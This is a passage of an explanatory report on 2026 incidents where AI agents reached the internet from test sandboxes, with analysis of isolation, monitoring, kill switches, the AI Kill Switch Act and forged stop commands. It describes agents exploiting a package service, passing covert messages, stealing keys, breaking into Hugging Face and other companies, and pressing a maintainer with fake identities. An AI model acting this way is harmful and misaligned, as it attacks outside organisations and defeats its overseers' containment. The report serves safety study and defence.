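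According to OpenAI's full technical report, the trouble grew out of training tasks that the models could not complete. On 8 May, an agent (a model working with tools) had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get them through Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. OpenAI had intended to keep agents on different tasks apart, but they found such notes and began exchanging messages. By 26 May, agents had used a fault in Artifactory to reach the internet.

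OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later incident didn't understand that agents were communicating. On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an evaluation called ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it, and the evaluation continued. Babcock and colleagues had worried in 2017 that false alarms would lead developers to switch off their tripwires, but this alarm was accurate.

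On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and removed the login that the sandboxes had shared. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), less than two days after the repair, agents reached the internet again by another route.

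The agents then searched Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for answers to their evaluation tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that people had accidentally published and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day.

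The agents also did damage inside OpenAI. By 19 July, they had administrator control of a research cluster and had set up public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. A model that escapes its test environment can therefore also make it easier for outsiders to access internal systems.

The same day, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to gain administrator access. OpenAI had given each run its own sandbox, but the runs shared Artifactory, so agents could read files left by earlier runs.

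OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The extent of the harm outside the company is less certain. In late July, OpenAI counted four compromised services, including Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, researchers later said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

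Unsolvable tasks seem to have driven much of the agents' effort to get past the barrier. For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face break-in.

A sandbox had also failed at Anthropic that spring. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape, and it reached the internet. The model then published details of what it had done, without being asked. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an email the model sent while he was in a park.

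### Environments left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. All three involved test environments from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models could use it without breaking through any barrier.

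Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to go further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

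The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's usual checks were also unlikely to find them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

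Anthropic's full review missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts its first search had overlooked, while gathering transcripts for METR, an AI evaluation organisation that was to investigate independently. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could afford such a search, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it.

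Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had mostly blamed the setup, because its prompts had told the models they were offline. For the September assessment, researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

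Meta had a similar failure with the same tester. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed Irregular for a configuration error that gave a Meta model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed another company's internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the developers whose models compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. This is presumably separate from the Hugging Face case, which began in OpenAI's own environment.

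Irregular replied that this had not been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The description is fair, since the models had no working barrier to escape from, but they still attacked companies. The Next Web treats Anthropic's four incidents as a failure in the supply chain for evaluations. This explains the Irregular cases well, because several developers relied on one supplier's setup and apparently none checked it. It doesn't explain OpenAI's case, in which the models got through barriers that OpenAI had tested.

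### When the tester allows internet access

AISI gave models internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of these runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

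The most serious attempt was to insert malicious code into a public software project. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

AISI had used virtual machines to separate the models from its other systems, and none of the models tried to break out of them. The models could still attack outside systems because AISI had left that route open. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

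AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI's agents had shared information through Artifactory, but the agents in AISI's runs could use the public internet. One left messages and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where later agents found and used them.

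Models can also cause trouble online without launching an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

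Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier incidents. But some of these cases arose in internal use, where tasks may require web access, so better-isolated test environments wouldn't prevent all of them. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

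### Finding missing barriers and strengthening weak ones

It is much easier to notice that someone forgot to set up a barrier than to find an unknown flaw in one. A tester who tried to open an outside web page from inside Irregular's environment would have discovered the connection within seconds. OpenAI would have learned very little from the same test, because its sandboxes had no direct internet access and, on 6 July, the rebuilt Artifactory also blocked the outside addresses.

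Anthropic now expects cybersecurity evaluations to run by default in sandboxes with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's API, which the test software uses to send text to the model and receive its replies. Testers should keep the API keys outside the sandbox and check the configuration before each evaluation. The rules also apply to outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April.

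Testers should also look for flaws that a configuration check would miss. They first have the model examine the sandbox's settings for weaknesses, then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model fails to escape, that is only modest evidence of safety, because it may behave differently over thousands of real runs. Anthropic therefore wants testers to spend a long time on these trials before an evaluation begins.

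In its redesign, OpenAI assumes that a model will eventually take over some part of the system. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster. Neither a sandbox nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and is restricting or replacing other services that could be used to get around the barriers. The aim is to leave few or no routes out even if a component or a whole cluster is compromised.

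The benefit of a second barrier depends on the two failing for different reasons. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a way through each barrier. If the chances are independent, it gets through both 0.01% of the time. But if both barriers rely on the same package service, a flaw in that service can open both, and a model with a 1% chance of finding that flaw then has a 1% chance of reaching the internet.

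Anthropic and OpenAI have both added monitoring that can interrupt a run. Anthropic's new classifier looks for unexpected internet access and aggressive attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI monitors models' written reasoning and actions, and expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

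The companies built or improved these monitors after learning what had gone wrong, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would do against something new. Anthropic also found that a separate monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to wrongly classify the environment as simulated. A network barrier isn't vulnerable to this error because it blocks the connection whatever the model claims.

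Other changes are intended to give models less reason to test the barriers. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved within the permitted limits. It also wants prompts to forbid internet use instead of stating that the model has no internet access. A model that finds a connection has then been told not to use it, whereas the old wording could lead it to conclude that the connection was part of a simulation. AISI is also adding checks that tasks are solvable, although some of its agents exceeded the permitted limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

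### Whether only an air gap will do

Some security specialists want to go further. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, head of cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can’t jump." Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl also thought developers should definitely consider an air gap. Both work for companies that sell security services, so they have some interest in recommending more security, but their argument still deserves consideration.

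OpenAI's isolation depended on software, and its models found previously unknown flaws in that software. Additional software barriers may also contain unknown flaws, and a model can look for them in thousands of runs at once. An air gap would have left agents with no network route to Hugging Face, even if they had taken over Artifactory completely. It would also have prevented the setup errors in Irregular's environments, provided nobody connected a network cable.

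The 2026 cases support a weaker conclusion than Sidhu's. A firewall that blocked outgoing traffic would probably have stopped the Irregular incidents, since the models had used an open connection. In AISI's case, the institute wanted the connection. Only the OpenAI case shows models defeating existing isolation without being told to. That design had a package service with an internet connection behind one set of barriers, so its failure doesn't show whether several independent barriers would hold.

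An air gap would also require changes to how outsiders test models. Anthropic's rules leave the API connected because the weights are normally on the developer's servers, while the sandbox may be somewhere else. Text still passes between them, so even an "offline" sandbox isn't air-gapped by Shirey's definition. To close this last connection, the developer would have to give the tester the weights or bring the tester into its own isolated facility. Giving out copies of the weights makes theft easier, and a tester working on the developer's premises and equipment may be less independent.

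The tester would have to supply the isolated environment with every package and document the task might require. If something is missing, the task may be impossible, which is how the trouble at OpenAI started. In an air-gapped environment, the model couldn't go online to look for the missing file, but the test would measure the tester's preparation as much as the model's capability.

Realism is harder to preserve in an isolated test. A human attacker can look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords, so a model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is. The developer could then release it with safeguards that are too weak. A cached copy of selected web pages would restore some realism, and OpenAI now limits high-risk work to a cached service. Such a service still needs careful design. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used an earlier version to create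 a repository on Hugging Face, so it was sending changes to outside sites as well as fetching pages.

Sealed tests can also give a misleading picture of how a model would behave outside them. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tried several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these results alone don't show whether they would have done the same to a real company.

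An air gap also does not protect the systems inside it from agents running there. OpenAI's agents took control of an internal research cluster, and they could have tried the same in a facility with no outside connections. The SL5 draft allows confined environments inside the air gap for models' own experiments. If these environments shared a package service like Artifactory, agents might use it to exchange messages or stolen keys.

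Official guidance since the incidents still allows connected tests. AISI recommends fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation, and doesn't want containment to depend on the model choosing not to test the sandbox's limits. It no longer treats open internet access as standard in its cyber tests and is adding finer network controls, so that a model might, for example, download approved tools without being able to message strangers.

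That seems a better rule than requiring an air gap for everything. An air gap is most justified when a highly capable model is tested with its safeguards off and the material it needs can be loaded in advance. For tests that need the live internet, Anthropic now works with outside evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its limits. AISI's response on 28 July would not have met that standard, because it stopped the runs within an hour of the alert but three days after the first attempts on real people and organisations.

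## Switching an AI system off by physical means

An emergency shutdown has four steps. Somebody or something detects the problem, a person or a rule decides to stop the system, somebody carries out the decision, and somebody confirms that the system has stopped. The delays at each step add up, so a switch that works in a second is little help if detection takes days, as it did at AISI.

### From detection to confirmation

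Even a good off switch won't be used against an attack that nobody detects. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor reliably caught only eight of the attacks and never caught 20 of them.

Staff can also make the wrong decision after an accurate alarm, as they did at OpenAI in June, when those on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Who has this authority is less settled outside the companies. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* describes experts who are still considering who would decide to use an emergency stop.

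Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes circuit breakers from escalation. A circuit breaker acts automatically when a measurement crosses a preset limit, as when a stock exchange halts trading in a crash or a nuclear reactor shuts itself down. In escalation, officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, and escalation for an AI that is deliberately resisting control.

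In the first few minutes, responders may not know which of these they face. An automatic stop that only a person can undo seems a sensible first step in both cases, provided a false alarm does little harm. Such a stop would be a poor way to control a national power grid, and Gruetzemacher generally advises against circuit breakers on that scale.

Confirming that an AI is off requires evidence it can't alter. A monitor that shows no activity may be broken, or the AI may have taken over the monitor's machine. Readings from a meter on the power cable are harder to falsify. Someone also has to check for other routes and machines, because OpenAI's tests after its July repair covered only routes its staff had thought of.

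### Four ways to stop a system

An operator can cut the power, disconnect the network, halt the software, or revoke the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that the system uses to reach other services.

| Method | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Dependence on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Seconds, once someone is at the switch | Everything running on those machines | Destroys unsaved work and evidence in memory; stops other services on the same machines | None |
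| Disconnecting the network | Seconds, once someone is at the cable or switch | All traffic in and out, but the AI keeps running inside | Cuts off users and remote staff | None if someone unplugs the cable; otherwise the network equipment must be intact |
| Halting the software | Seconds to minutes | One run, one model or a whole cluster | Usually the mildest, since staff can save work first | The control software must be intact |
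| Revoking credentials | Minutes, or longer if services keep accepting old tokens until they expire | Only services that check those credentials | Stops other programs that share them | None from the AI, but staff must find every credential |

Software controls are the most precise. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which, according to Axios, can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

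The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution about relying on revoking credentials to stop AI agents. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in early July. It found that on 8 July an agent rebuilt the message board using requests that needed no credentials. Two days later, an agent recovered 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed on the internet. OpenAI couldn't revoke these itself because they belonged to accounts on another company's service. Agents could also forge new credentials with the signing key they had stolen from Artifactory.

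Halting the software has a similar weakness. An agent with administrator control of a cluster, as OpenAI's agents had by 19 July, could in principle restart whatever the staff had stopped. Pulling out a network cable or cutting the power avoids this problem because software can't plug a cable back in.

When an AI is attacking outside systems, disconnecting the network is usually the best first step, because it ends the attack from the disconnected machines and leaves the evidence in memory. Staff can then halt the software and, if that fails, cut the power. If the AI is damaging systems inside the facility, disconnecting the outside network won't stop it, and staff may have to cut the power immediately.

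### Why an immediate power cut is not always safe

Industrial machinery has had emergency stops for decades, and the international standard ISO 13850 sets out how they should work. An emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function. After someone presses the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. Under the standard, an emergency stop may back up other protections but not replace them.

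A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** power to the motors and other moving parts goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. Category 2 doesn't qualify because it leaves the power on, so the machine could move again.

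A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors, so a category 0 stop makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. In a category 1 stop, it would crouch or sit down before losing power. An industrial arm is easier to stop suddenly if it has brakes that lock when the power fails, but an electromagnetic gripper would still drop whatever it was holding.

A controlled stop, in which a robot crouches before its power is cut, takes time. If the misbehaving AI model also controls the crouch, it could use that time for something else. A separate, simple controller should therefore lower the robot, and a timer should cut the power after a few seconds whether or not the robot has finished crouching.

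These standards don't cover data centres, but the same choice arises there. A sudden power cut can corrupt files and erase memory, including evidence of what the AI was doing. It also stops any other service on the same machines, including any that a hospital depends on. If the switch cuts the cooling pumps but leaves the servers running, the servers may overheat.

Data centres are also designed to keep their servers running on batteries and generators when the grid fails, so disconnecting the building from the grid achieves little until the fuel runs out. An effective switch has to cut the backup supply as well.

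A data centre's version of a category 1 stop might disconnect the outside network immediately, allow two minutes to save memory, and then cut power to the servers with a timer that no server can change. The AI would keep running for those two minutes, but it couldn't send anything out.

For some work, even the two minutes may be unnecessary. Suppose a training run on 10,000 accelerators saves its progress every hour. A sudden stop would lose half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 accelerator-hours. At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, that is $15,000, which is very little for a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. A gradual stop is much easier to justify when outsiders depend on the system.

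Pausing a run while the servers stay on resembles a category 2 stop. Pausing is a reasonable response to an uncertain alarm, but a machine builder couldn't use a category 2 stop as the emergency stop.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools are designed to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

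In the slowest case the rules allow, the alert takes 30 minutes and the responders take another 30. Assuming the pause itself takes five minutes to carry out, the agent can run for 65 minutes after detection, plus any time before the monitor noticed.

Agents can do a lot in 65 minutes. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

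The delay also leaves time for the weights to be stolen. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, a model could send out a full one-terabyte copy in a little over 13 minutes, before the responders had to decide. A cap on outgoing data gives them time to act. With the one-megabit-per-second cap from the earlier example, only about 490 megabytes, or 0.05% of the terabyte, could leave in 65 minutes.

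OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning in July if it had been running, so a shutdown that took an hour would have been fast enough. The agents took days to find a way into another company's systems, though individual steps took minutes.

The most valuable part of the rule is probably its new default, which is to stop the evaluation unless the staff on call have a reason to let it continue. In June, the default was to let it run. The new default helps only if the monitor's alerts are right often enough that responders keep taking them seriously.

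OpenAI's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which could cut the decision time to seconds. Hugging Face has made a smaller change, promising in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a severe alert will page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### What a switch cannot reach

A switch stops only the machines connected to it. ISO 13850 requires the designer to define which part of the machinery each emergency-stop button covers, and to make this clear to users. For an AI system, it can be hard to list the machines a switch must cover. Axios points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

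On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained control of a customer's application on Modal, another company's cloud platform, and used it as a base for later attacks. The models were still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped them from planning anything new. But a program that an agent leaves on another company's server can keep running after the model has stopped, and only that company can switch the server off.

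Shutdown is much harder if the model itself has been copied. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown technically relatively straightforward while an AI is confined to data centres. Responders would have to find the hardware it is running on, for example from its internet address, and turn that hardware off. Once copies have spread to personal computers, finding them could be effectively impossible, and it is unclear whether anyone could shut them all down.

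Barnett and colleagues list last resorts for further research, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. They also rate how ready various controls are for use. They see no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting AI at data centres, but controls on consumer computers don't yet have working prototypes.

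Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by the damage they do. The mildest disrupt at most a single data centre. The next class includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. The most severe responses shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve these for an imminent loss of human control over the future. Such a shutdown would itself be a catastrophe, which is a strong argument for stopping a system while it is still in one building.

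A successful shutdown may not last, because an AI could hide dormant copies that restart when people reconnect the network. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to remove the threat before they lift any restrictions. Systems would then return in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. Gruetzemacher concedes that a hidden copy split across thousands of home devices would run very slowly. No AI is known to have hidden a copy of itself this way, but responders would still find it hard to prove that no copy existed.

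Switching off an AI system also doesn't undo the effects it has already had on other systems. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset there. Turning off the model wouldn't have removed the dataset or any copies that strangers had downloaded. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 wouldn't have cleaned the systems that had already run its malicious package.

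### Reluctance to stop a valuable service

The person who can switch off an AI system may have good reasons not to. Shutting down a popular service over a false alarm costs the company money and annoys its customers, and a real emergency may look harmless for the first half hour. Shutting a system down is easier when few people use it. OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures during limited internal use that its earlier tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control.

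OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training after the Hugging Face incident, at what it describes as significant cost, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. So a developer will sometimes stop valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom, who thought the effort was genuine but expected how long it lasted to depend partly on market pressure.

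Officials may also wait too long to restrict an AI system if they expect a narrow order to cut off every user. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

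Backups make it easier to decide to switch an AI system off. If a hospital can switch to an older model or to paper records, stopping the newer model does less harm. Gruetzemacher extends this to whole countries, arguing that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if they expect the damage to be manageable.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, a bill would turn part of this chain into law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system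 only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving its users to an earlier version, and would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't specify a physical switch, and a company could comply entirely through software.

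The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a company to take any of these actions. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no such harm. They include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI concealing its actions from a monitor, and an AI pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

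The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means, a step that a simple off switch doesn't include. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

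Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

The reporting deadline looks too long for an emergency. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but OpenAI's agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face in four days. DHS would have to learn of a fast-moving incident some other way.

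*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill and cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Yet the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a structured test, though a lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox. The bill would probably not cover the internal model that drove the attack either, because it was never offered to customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes both problems. If Congress wants to prevent a repeat, the bill needs to cover internal models and tests that go wrong.

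DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the law would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate, and that future models might bypass the switch. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also doubts that a kill switch will work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

Other critics think the switch itself would be a risk. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. It argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would give attackers a way to disable AI in banks and power grids, and that foreign governments would avoid American systems. It also argues that revenue and computing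 power are poor measures of danger.

The comparison with the chip is weaker than it looks, because the bill gives the government no access of its own. The company carries out the order, and companies that host their own models can already turn them off. Attackers could still forge or steal a stop command sent over a network, but the bill would let a company keep its final switch on site. The objection to the bill's measures of danger is stronger, because a new and dangerous model might have earned nothing in the previous year.

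The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. In September, a single Republican objection blocked a senator's attempt to fast-track a shutdown bill, The News International reports. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The title points to a difficulty for any country acting alone, because a British switch would not stop a system running in the United States.

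## Remote stop commands and the risk that others send them

A physical off switch only helps people who can get to the building. A developer whose model runs in another company's data centre needs a remote override to stop the model without that company's help. The system then has to obey a remote message immediately, whatever else it is doing. An outsider who can convincingly forge that message can inject a command through a channel that the designers built on purpose.

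A forged stop command could matter more than it seems to next to stolen weights or a hijacked agent, because an intruder might use one to stop a monitoring system just before doing something it would have caught.

### Unauthorised stops on the railways

Railways have long used remote stop commands. In Poland, any train or trackside post can send an analogue radio signal that orders all trains within a small radius to make an emergency stop. In August 2023, unauthorised people began sending this signal. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) reported that 20 trains were halted. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 were stopped or delayed that weekend, in at least four regions. The following Tuesday, unauthorised signals stopped another 25, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases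 of railway disruptions*.

Poland's train radio system had no encryption or authentication, so receivers couldn't verify who had sent a stop command. Investigators struggled to establish a motive. Police arrested two Polish men, one a serving police officer. *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reports that a Polish security official called the stops sabotage in support of Russia, while a cybersecurity website described them as most likely a prank.

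The designers left the signal open because someone who sees a car stuck on a crossing has to stop the trains within seconds, and a forgotten password could kill people. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that, according to the railway's operator, the false signals had not affected safety, because the stop system is separate from the equipment that controls traffic. Whoever sent the signals could halt trains but couldn't set a route or change a traffic signal. An AI developer can copy this part of the design by building an override channel that accepts only a stop command.

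On American trains, a device on the last carriage sends its status to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command, as SecurityWeek explains. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the link between them authenticates messages poorly. It relies on a checksum, a number calculated from the message to detect accidental transmission errors. Anyone who knows the message format can calculate the checksum, so it doesn't show who sent the message.

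An attacker could use the link to stop a train suddenly or to make its brakes fail, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). Brake failure is worse, because it defeats the link's safety function. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weakness when it last revised the advisory, in September 2025. It describes the flaw as "not exploitable remotely", apparently because an attacker must be within radio range. The attack is still remote injection as defined here, because it requires no physical access to the train. The weakness is in a protocol that several manufacturers share, and the rail industry's association is working on new equipment and protocols to replace it.

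Authentication doesn't fully solve the problem either, because even several checks offer little protection if they all depend on secrets that an outsider has had years to learn. In April 2026, a student in the Taiwanese city of Taichung allegedly used radios at home to send a general alarm to the high-speed railway's control centre, which told four trains to halt, delaying them by 48 minutes. A legislator said that the student had got through seven layers of verification, Taipei Times (2026) reports. According to SC Media's *Taiwanese student arrested for halting high-speed trains with radio hack*, the railway had reportedly not changed the relevant radio settings for 19 years.

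### How many people should approve a stop

As with signed updates, each extra approval required for a signed stop command makes the command harder to forge but makes a genuine one easier to block. The trade-off is more serious for a stop command, because a keyholder can block it just by being asleep when the alarm goes off.

Suppose five people hold keys. In an emergency, each can be reached with probability 0.9. Each key is compromised with probability 0.01, and all of these events are independent. If a stop needs k approvals, the chance of getting them is

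P(stop) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from five. Replacing 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.1 with 0.99 gives the chance that an attacker has enough keys to forge a stop.

| Approvals needed | A genuine stop succeeds | An attacker can forge a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.000005% |
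| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00000001% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one makes forgery about 5,000 times less likely, but a genuine stop command fails about once in 117 attempts rather than once in 100,000.

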